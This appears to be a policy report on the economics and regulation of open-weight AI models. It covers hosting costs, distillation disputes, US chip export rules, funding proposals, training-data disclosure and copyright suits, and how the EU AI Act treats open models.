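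According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, customers get the Contributor price in exchange for letting Meta train on everything they send and receive. At that price, someone who accepts the terms has almost no financial reason to buy a computer. A law firm or hospital probably can't accept them, and for such users privacy is a better reason than price to run a model in-house.

The calculation favours the computer in two ways. It treats Glimmer as a substitute for much larger models, when the fair comparison is with the cheapest service that does the same job equally well. It also leaves out labour. If maintaining the machine takes $1,500 of someone's time each month, F rises to $1,650 and the break-even volume against Muse Spark 1.1 to about 1.1 billion tokens. A host spreads that labour over thousands of customers and keeps its chips busy at night. At OpenRouter's average price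 of 14 cents, even a computer that needed no maintenance would have to process about 1.1 billion tokens a month to break even.

The figures are far higher for the largest models. K3's files would fit on sixteen data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Renting these chips at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost about $46,700 a month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $10 for input and $50 for output, averages $14 per million tokens, so renting the chips to run K3 would break even against it at 3.3 billion tokens a month. Breaking even against Moonshot's own service would take 11 billion, or roughly 4,200 tokens every second. Few organisations have that much steady work, so most K3 users will pay a host, and Moonshot can collect its share.

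### Investors and distillation

Taboga's study of share prices shows how exposed the smaller developers are. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the launch of K3, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%. Alibaba's fell only 0.7% and Tencent's 1.3%, while Xiaomi's rose 3.9%, though all three companies also publish models. Investors apparently saw K3 as a threat to companies that sell little besides models.

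The evidence is suggestive at best. Companies were reporting earnings that week, investors were reassessing chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not try to separate K3's effect from theirs. Still, general bad news does not easily explain why Z.ai fell so much further than Alibaba. Each strong open-weight release seems to make it harder for other open-weight developers to raise money. But investors had not lost interest in the whole group. Moonshot, which had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June, was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of around $30 billion.

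Some of these companies have kept training costs down through distillation, since training a model to copy a closed model's answers is cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. Closed developers object to unauthorized distillation because a rival benefits from research it didn't pay for and may give the resulting model away.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which it attributed about 3.4 million to Moonshot. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*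 (2026). The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

Distillation is weaker than these numbers might suggest, particularly for agents. A model that learns by imitation sees the situations its teacher got into, but in use it also meets situations that its own mistakes create. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

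1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model trained on a teacher's answers has a 1% chance of departing from the teacher's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% for a ten-step task and 63% for a hundred-step one. The model can still complete the task if it knows how to recover. Models learn to recover when they practise tasks themselves and receive a score for the result, and they learn much less about it from the teacher's answers alone. Closed developers also hide or summarise their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

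OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their detection and blocking of distillation. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimate they are three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost access to distillation entirely. This is one company's internal estimate, but it comes from people well placed to know. It implies that losing distillation would set DeepSeek back by several months, which would matter to a company selling coding tools but would hardly put open-weight models out of business.

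### The remote-access rule

American law already barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia, because the ban covered moving the hardware, not using it over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements.

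The News International also reports that Chinese companies need a licence to use overseas clusters equivalent to about 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips. (It gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, while ABC News reports that the rule applied immediately.) Any overseas cluster large enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time will exceed that threshold. Meta used about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would take 750 of those chips nearly five years.

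Reports of delays soon followed. Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model, in November, but may not release it until early 2027 or later. It released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said it would train its next generation of models on Chinese chips.

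The rule cannot be the main cause of all of this. Most of the training for a model due in November would have happened before the rule existed, and The News International says anti-distillation measures had already slowed GLM-5.5. The cancelled deal is better evidence of the rule's effect, because it removes chips that Moonshot could have used for a future model. If the rule works as intended, its main effect on releases will appear in 2027.

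The size of that effect will depend on Chinese chips. EconoTimes cites an estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%. China's share comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legal imports and imports that broke the rules. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects Chinese chips to be adequate for running some models but not for training the most advanced ones. Sun thinks DeepSeek is better placed than Z.ai or Moonshot because it has designed for efficiency and already uses Huawei chips for some of its work.

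The rule applies to closed and open Chinese models alike. But Chinese companies produce most of the largest open-weight models, so a measure meant to slow China also slows the supply of new models that American companies can download, though it doesn't affect those already published.

### Proposals to pay for open models

A government could make a purchase commitment for a model that does not yet exist, agreeing to pay a fixed sum or buy a certain amount of service once a developer published weights that met an agreed standard. Donors did something similar in 2009, when they pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The developer would know that it could recover its costs even if hosts later drove the price down.

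But vaccines stay useful for much longer than AI models. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a standard that looks demanding when officials write the contract could be ordinary by the time anyone meets it. The contract would have to define the standard relative to the best closed models on the delivery date. It would also have to pay the developer directly, because if the government bought hosted tokens instead, the money might go to a host that had contributed nothing to training.

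DeepTech深科技's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department announced its Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August. The department plans to develop a series of open-weight models for scientific research with companies, national laboratories and universities. Public money suits this purpose well because a model for materials science or fusion may be valuable even if it never attracts enough paying customers.

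The initiative belongs to the Genesis Mission, the department's wider programme for AI in science. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The $2.4 billion figure can mislead because it consists of tools and computing credits for the whole mission. Credits for a closed model may help a scientist, but they don't fund an open one. The mission also has to compete for public funds, and its head, Darío Gil, has had to rebut reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if the initiative succeeds, a family of scientific models would not replace the general and coding models that most businesses download.

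Under paid distillation rights, a closed developer would sell permission to train on its outputs, and an open-weight developer would save on research without creating thousands of false accounts. But the two might not be able to agree on a price. If the closed developer expects to lose $500 million in sales to a good free imitation, and the open-weight developer, whose margins are thin, expects to gain only $100 million from it, no fee would satisfy both. Customers would get most of the benefit through lower prices, but they are not party to the deal. Distillation rights could still work for narrow uses that don't threaten the seller, such as a small medical model, or for older models whose sales have declined. For anything close to the best closed models, a government or foundation would probably have to cover the difference.

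The Manhattan Institute proposes rewarding labs for open releases with legal protection instead of money. The leading American labs are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking prosecution for collusion. Under the proposal, a lab that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because they can't plan around American releases, which are voluntary and irregular, a complaint supported by Meta's record in 2026.

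This would cost taxpayers little, and a schedule would address the dependence on each company's changing strategy more directly than a grant for a single model. But a lab will accept only if it values cooperation more than the sales it gives up, and it will then want to release the weakest model that qualifies. There is also some tension in the exchange, because anyone can distil a published model without an account that its developer could block. The labs could limit that loss by releasing models a generation or two old. But if those models were weaker than the latest from DeepSeek or Moonshot, few developers would have a reason to switch.

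## Why publishing weights is not the same as disclosing how a model was made

Governments are paying for open models, and they are also asking developers to reveal more about how they make their models. A company that publishes its weights may still have more to reveal, because weights contain no readable record of the text the developer used, the tests it ran or the accidents that followed.

### What weights reveal and what they hide

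A disclosure duty can require technical documentation, information about training data, safety plans and test results, incident reports, and labels on generated content.

Technical documentation describes a model's design and the resources that went into it. An open-weight release, as Michaelov and colleagues define it, already includes a full account of the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and enough code to run the model. It need not include the training settings, the energy consumed or the training compute, which several laws use as a threshold. A common approximation for language models is

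C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training. Anyone can work out N from the files, but not D. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so two models with files of identical size could face different rules.

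A model's weights reveal very little about where its training text came from, how much there was or how the developer filtered it. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite a passage, which suggests that it was trained on that passage, but a model that can't recite a book may still have been trained on it. Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers may need a model's data or training code, as well as its weights, to explain its behaviour. *Instella* (2025), a paper on a family of small models with published data recipes and code, adds that secrecy about data makes it hard to check whether test questions leaked into training.

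Safety plans and test results set out which dangers a developer looked for, what it found and what result would have stopped the release. Outsiders benefit a good deal from having the weights, because they can run their own tests without an account that the developer could close. But they still can't learn what the developer knew beforehand, and their tests come after publication, when nobody can recall the files.

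A model's weights contain no information about incidents, the serious harms and security failures that occur once people are using the model. The developer may not know about these incidents, so a reporting duty designed for closed services would require it to provide information that only hosts and users have.

EU law now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, so that software can recognise the text, images or sound as machine-made. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A closed developer can add the mark on its own servers, while someone running downloaded weights controls the software and can delete the step that adds it. A developer could try to train the mark into the weights, but fine-tuning might weaken it.

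### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), produced by a team based mainly at Stanford, is the most detailed measure of what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's flagship model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. For example, one indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether it publishes risk evaluations when it releases the model.

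Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores. This stage raised scores by nearly ten points on average, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

The mean score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall reflects reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. But 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter, so the two means are not fully comparable.

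Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, both overall and in all three groups of indicators. The means work out at about 50 and 35. However, IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The median open-weight developer scored 32 and the median closed one 37.

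The table gives the share of available points that six companies earned on five topics. The first four published the weights of their flagship models.

| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Training compute and its costs | 11% | 44% | 22% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| How the developer acquired data | 17% | 17% | 33% | 100% | 25% | 8% |
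| Risks and risk tests | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 100% | 57% | 71% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are well ahead of the two closed developers on the model itself, but well behind on risk tests and monitoring. Much of that lead comes from publishing the weights. Wan and colleagues caution that an American team may have missed some Chinese disclosures, even though a Chinese speaker did an extra search. They add that Chinese companies may answer to their government in ways the Index doesn't cover. This could explain part of the gap for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not for Meta, which wrote its own report.

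IBM's full marks for monitoring show that developers of open-weight models can make this kind of disclosure. In several places, the Index also gives credit to a company that says it lacks some information and names whoever holds it. A law could similarly let a developer that lacks incident reports refer the regulator to the hosts.

### Three reasons to think disclosure is harmless

One can argue that disclosure rules will do little harm to open-weight developers, because these developers already publish much of what the rules require, the paperwork costs little compared with training, and openness attracts users.

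The Index is evidence against the first claim, at least for the most important suppliers. IBM was the only company in the Index to release code for both training and running its flagship model. A duty to describe data or report safety tests would therefore require DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta to disclose much that they have not published.

The claim about cost is stronger. IBM told the Index that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. If documenting a model took two people one year, at $150,000 each, the $300,000 total would be 3% of Granite's cost but under 0.2% of the $170 million estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. It would also be slightly more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent teaching R1 to reason, so the burden is heavier for developers that spend less on training.

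A summary of training data should take much less time than that. The EU's template is six pages long, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, point out that small research teams have filled it in well "without being overburdened". They give no figures for staff time, but the quality of those summaries means a large company would find it hard to claim that it lacks the resources. Safety results are different because a developer has to run tests before it can report them. Alibaba's zero for risks could mean that it tested Qwen 3 and published nothing, or that it did not test. Complying would cost little if it has already run the tests, but could be expensive if it has not.

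Users clearly like weights they can download, but there is little sign that most of them care about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads on Hugging Face, found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Users may simply have chosen better models, so the drop does not show that disclosure drives them away. The most capable models often come from companies that keep their data secret, and *Instella* concedes that earlier models of its size with fully published recipes performed considerably worse than ordinary open-weight ones.

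Business customers may value disclosure more. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the three highest scorers in the Index, all sell mainly to companies, and IBM's advertising contrasts Granite with models trained on pirated data. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants to know more about it. Openness about data could so help a supplier like IBM win contracts, but it might not improve DeepSeek's standing among programmers who want cheap tokens.

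Even with two of the three claims weakened, disclosure would be only a minor nuisance if the facts disclosed were harmless, but facts about training data may not be harmless.

### Disclosures that led to copyright suits

A developer that names its datasets gives copyright owners evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. For example, Communications Litigation Today's *Nvidia Used Authors' Works to Train AI LLMs, Alleges Copyright Class Action* (2024) describes a complaint that relies on Nvidia's acknowledgement that it trained its early NeMo Megatron models on The Pile, a public dataset from the research group EleutherAI. About 12% of The Pile was Books3, a collection of pirated books, so any author who found their own book in it had grounds to accuse Nvidia.

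In May 2026 a federal judge let three authors proceed with a claim over one Megatron model. The judge also refused to dismiss allegations about "unidentified models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). A developer's openness about one model can therefore lead to litigation over others it has kept quiet about.

Apple faces a similar problem. Its paper on OpenELM, a small model it gave away, said the training data included RedPajama, which drew on Books3. Two authors sued in September 2025, and according to 9to5Mac, their complaint also alleges that Apple probably used the same books for the language models in its own products. The complaint in *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026) also starts from Adobe's research, which named the dataset behind its SlimLM models.

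The risk comes from naming the training data, whether or not the weights are public. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, but a research paper it published in 2021 described a training dataset taken largely from The Pile. *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how authors used that paper against the company. *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (Publishers Weekly, 2025) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, whose lawyers called it the largest publicly reported copyright recovery.

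A European case shows how keeping training data secret can protect a developer. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a non-binding opinion for the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. A published list of sources might have settled whether it had. Szpunar also finds that copying works for training does not conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice their owners. If the court agrees, European suits over training will be harder to win, and disclosing training data will carry less legal risk in Europe than in the United States.

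Secrecy does not always protect companies from copyright suits, however. A judge dismissed a suit by authors against the software company Databricks, but let them file again with evidence from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the new complaint survived. Publishers Weekly's *New Lawsuit Links AI Copyright Infringement to a Single Act* reports that the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul sued eight companies at once in March 2026. They included OpenAI and xAI, which scored 8% and 0% in the Index for disclosing how they acquire data.

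What matters to a developer is how much disclosure adds to a risk it already runs:

Expected extra cost = (p₁ − p₀) × L

where p₁ is the chance of having to pay copyright owners after disclosure, p₀ is the chance without it, and L is the amount. If L is $1.5 billion, a difference of one percentage point is worth $15 million, more than IBM spent on the whole of Granite 3 8B. If the data contains nothing that anyone could successfully sue over, L is close to zero and disclosure costs only some legal fees. So the objection is right that disclosure can be expensive, but it is most expensive for developers with the most to hide. A legislator could reasonably count that in the duty's favour. The hard cases lie in between, with developers that used ordinary web pages and do not know what a court will decide.

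Many developers have responded to the lawsuits by disclosing less. *The Common Pile v0.1*, a paper from EleutherAI, says the lawsuits "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but have drastically reduced transparency. EleutherAI is an interested party, since its own dataset, The Pile, went offline under pressure from copyright owners. Still, its account is consistent with the Index, where developers averaged 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data, the lowest score of any major topic.

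### Olmo and Apertus

Olmo and Apertus are test cases for whether a developer can publish its training data and keep operating. Ai2 releases the training data for Olmo. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research programme whose developers removed material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from older copies of the pages. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the developers also declared in the Apertus summary that they used no customer data, no commercially licensed data and no crawler of their own.

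None of the suits described above names Ai2 or the Swiss AI Initiative as a defendant. Careful data selection may be one reason, at least for Apertus. Another is that plaintiffs could win far less money from a research institute than from Apple or Nvidia. Ai2 still faces some risk, because most ordinary web text is under copyright and anyone can search Olmo's data for their own work.

These projects show that full disclosure is practical for a developer with outside funding and no need to sell access to its models. They are weaker evidence that Meta or Alibaba could do the same, because those companies are wealthy enough to attract lawsuits and would have to describe data they chose without expecting to publish a list. Meta could follow the Apertus approach for its next model, but it can't change the data it used to train the last one.

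### Who has published the EU's data summaries

Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The template asks for the size of the data only in broad bands, which for text are under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. Maynard notes that Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, falls in the same top band as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Providers must also list public datasets and the top 10% of the domains they crawled. *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether this meant 10% of all domains together or 10% for each type of content.

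*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a leading lab. The paper grades the summaries with 242 checks for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether copyright owners and others can act on it). Four passed, and Microsoft's Phi summary failed.

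The numbers rose after the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the totals in its title. Later that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, how they comply with copyright rules. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one. Enforcement probably explains much of the increase, but the lab also had longer to search, and developers had released more models.

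| Model | Weights published | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Yes | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | Yes | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (Nvidia) | Yes | B | C+ |
| MiniMax M3 | Yes | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | No | C | D+ |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Yes | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | D+ | D+ |
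| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | No summary found | No summary found |
| Granite 4.2 (IBM) | Yes | No summary found | No summary found |

Small European developers mostly have the best grades, and large companies that publish weights have about the same grades as those that don't. DeepSeek-V4, which anyone may use for any purpose, has one of the worst summaries on the list. The lab could not find a summary for the recent Granite models from IBM, which came first in the Index. The lab describes its list of missing summaries as preliminary, and some may exist on pages that are hard to find. None of its lists include Qwen, Kimi, GLM or Olmo, so the tracker provides no evidence about several of the most important open-weight families.

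In August the lab found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they used. The archive changes over time, so a publisher can't tell whether its pages were in the training data. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for such a list. No summary mentioned any dataset involved in current lawsuits over AI training.

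These omissions are what one would expect from companies afraid of copyright suits. They also explain why the duty has created so little legal risk for developers so far, since a summary that leaves out the disputed datasets gives plaintiffs almost nothing to use. If the Commission insisted on complete lists of datasets and domains, that risk would rise for both open-weight and closed developers. But according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not plan to audit the data and will rely on complaints and on warnings from a panel of independent experts.

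## How the EU AI Act treats open models

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including providers of open models, to produce a summary of the model's training data and a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of open models are exempt from three other duties if they meet certain conditions, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

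Articles 51 to 55 contain most of these rules, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission alone can enforce the rules, so a provider that disagrees with its reading can expect a dispute.

A separate exemption in Article 2(12) covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) but not the models inside them, which causes some confusion. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, like a tool for sorting job applications, or fall under the banned practices in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. An open-source chatbot must therefore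 still let people know that they are talking to a machine.

### Which models and developers the rules cover

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It chose that threshold as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large training set, but parameter count alone does not determine whether a model qualifies. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold.

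A developer can also work out the compute from its hardware:

C = K × L × H × U

where K is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed they achieved. Ai2 trained its largest Olmicro model on 128 chips for about a week. If these were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, the total was about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the model is probably too small for the rules.

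The threshold is only a guide. A model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does only one thing.

The provider is usually whoever developed the model and first made it available in the EU. Uploading the files to a public library counts as making the model available, even if it is free. The provider of the Qwen models on Hugging Face is therefore Alibaba, not Hugging Face. Developers outside the EU are also covered unless they clearly exclude use of the model there, as MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 appears to do. If another company built H3 into a product and sold it in the EU anyway, that company would break MiniMax's licence, and the Commission would treat it as the model's provider. The company would then have to summarise the model's training data without having seen it.

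### Licences and payments that end the exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a free and open-source licence. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. The licence may require users to credit the developer, or to share their own versions on the same terms. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate licences for particular commercial uses.

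Most of the restrictive licences that developers adopted in 2026 fail this test:

| Model | Main licence condition | Free and open under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT licence | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 licence | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 licence | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | No |
| MiniMax M3 | Free commercial use only for products earning up to $20 million a year | No |
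| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for larger companies that sell model access | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $50 million revenue threshold for certain businesses | No |

The Commission's guidelines are less clear about bans on dangerous uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing terms, but a later one accepts safety terms that reasonably restrict high-risk uses, if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A ban on using a model to design weapons would probably be allowed, but a ban on using it to build competing models would not. Many licences contain long lists of forbidden uses that fall between these two, and no court has ruled on them.

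The developer must not monetise the model either, and the Commission's definition of monetisation covers more than charging for the download. A licence that is free for academics but not for businesses counts, and so does requiring people to buy support before they can get the model. A developer that offers its model only on its own website also monetises it if it charges for access or shows users paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in exchange for a download counts too, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. A developer could therefore lose its exemption if it asks for a name and email address on a download form and its sales team uses the answers.

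The exemption allows optional paid services. DeepSeek can sell access to V4-Pro on its own platform because anyone may download the same model and run it elsewhere. A developer may also sell a premium version with extra features. Developers can therefore keep the exemption if they use free weights to advertise a paid service, as Z.ai does, but not if they charge hosts, as Moonshot does. As a result, the developers with the strongest case for earning back some of what they spent on the largest models are the most likely to lose the exemption.

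Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. This information must at least cover what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and what people need to run it. The developer does not have to publish training code or describe the training data in as much detail as the Open Source Initiative requires.

### What an exempt provider still has to do

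The table compares the duties of a provider that meets all these conditions with those of other providers.

| Duty | Exempt open model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
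| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that published weights and usage information already provide a good deal of transparency. It keeps the copyright duties because weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer obtained it. The copyright policy must respect publishers' decisions to opt their work out of training.

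This reasoning is sound, but it limits the exemption's value. Technical documentation costs little compared with training, as IBM's figures for Granite suggest, and the duties that remain are the ones most likely to expose a developer to a copyright suit. A small team may be glad not to need an EU representative, but few companies would give up significant licence revenue to keep the exemption.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so R1, which DeepSeek built on V3's base model, has the same 2027 deadline as V3. Llama 3.1 also has until 2027, and Meta does not have to retrain it to remove data already used in training.

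### When a model becomes a systemic risk

The exemption ends when a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Six times the active parameters times the training tokens gives:

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

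Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute that the EU AI Act sets as its threshold for systemic risk, and Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times that threshold. Llama's licence also fails the Act's test for open-source licences, but even under an MIT licence the model would not qualify for the open-source exemption, because its training compute is over the threshold.

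The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the calculation above adapts the formula by counting only those 37 billion. With the full 671 billion, the result would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The lower figure is more accurate, because the Commission's more general method counts the operations the developer's computers actually perform.

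Llama's training compute can also be estimated from its hardware use. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its H100 example, Meta's 31 million chip-hours come to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by almost half, but both are far above the threshold. The choice of method could matter for a model near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

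Developers must include in training compute the first long training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private training data, even data they throw away. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. If computing cost is a fair guide, R1's reasoning stage added only about 5% to V3's total, but this stage may account for a much larger share of compute in newer models.

Developers can also leave out the compute used to train a model they distil. Meta does not have to count the training of Muse Spark towards the total for Muse Glimmer, which learned from its outputs. Generating private outputs does count, but it takes comparatively little compute. A trillion tokens from a teacher with 50 billion active parameters would take about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach that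 threshold. Distillation can therefore produce a model that is much more capable than one would expect from its official compute.

The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest that classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. An open-weight developer could cite the four-month lag behind the best closed models. The Commission says the standard will rise as models improve, which helps that argument. But the provider has to prove its case and must comply with the rules while it waits for an answer. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished.

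Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it lets open-weight developers know before training begins which rules are likely to apply. A threshold based on test results would follow risk more closely, but developers might not know which rules applied until the model was ready to publish.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Companies often fine-tune open-weight models, and the Act would be unworkable if each of them took on all the original developer's duties. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant if the compute used for the modification is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

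A third of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 4.9 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of support tickets would use about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.007% of the original compute, far too little to become the provider. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

A different limit applies when the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is a systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Had DeepSeek kept V3's token count secret, a company unable to estimate the compute would have become a provider, with the legal duties that brings, after training on just 150 billion tokens. The exemption makes such secrecy easier, because an exempt provider does not have to give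 its customers technical documentation.

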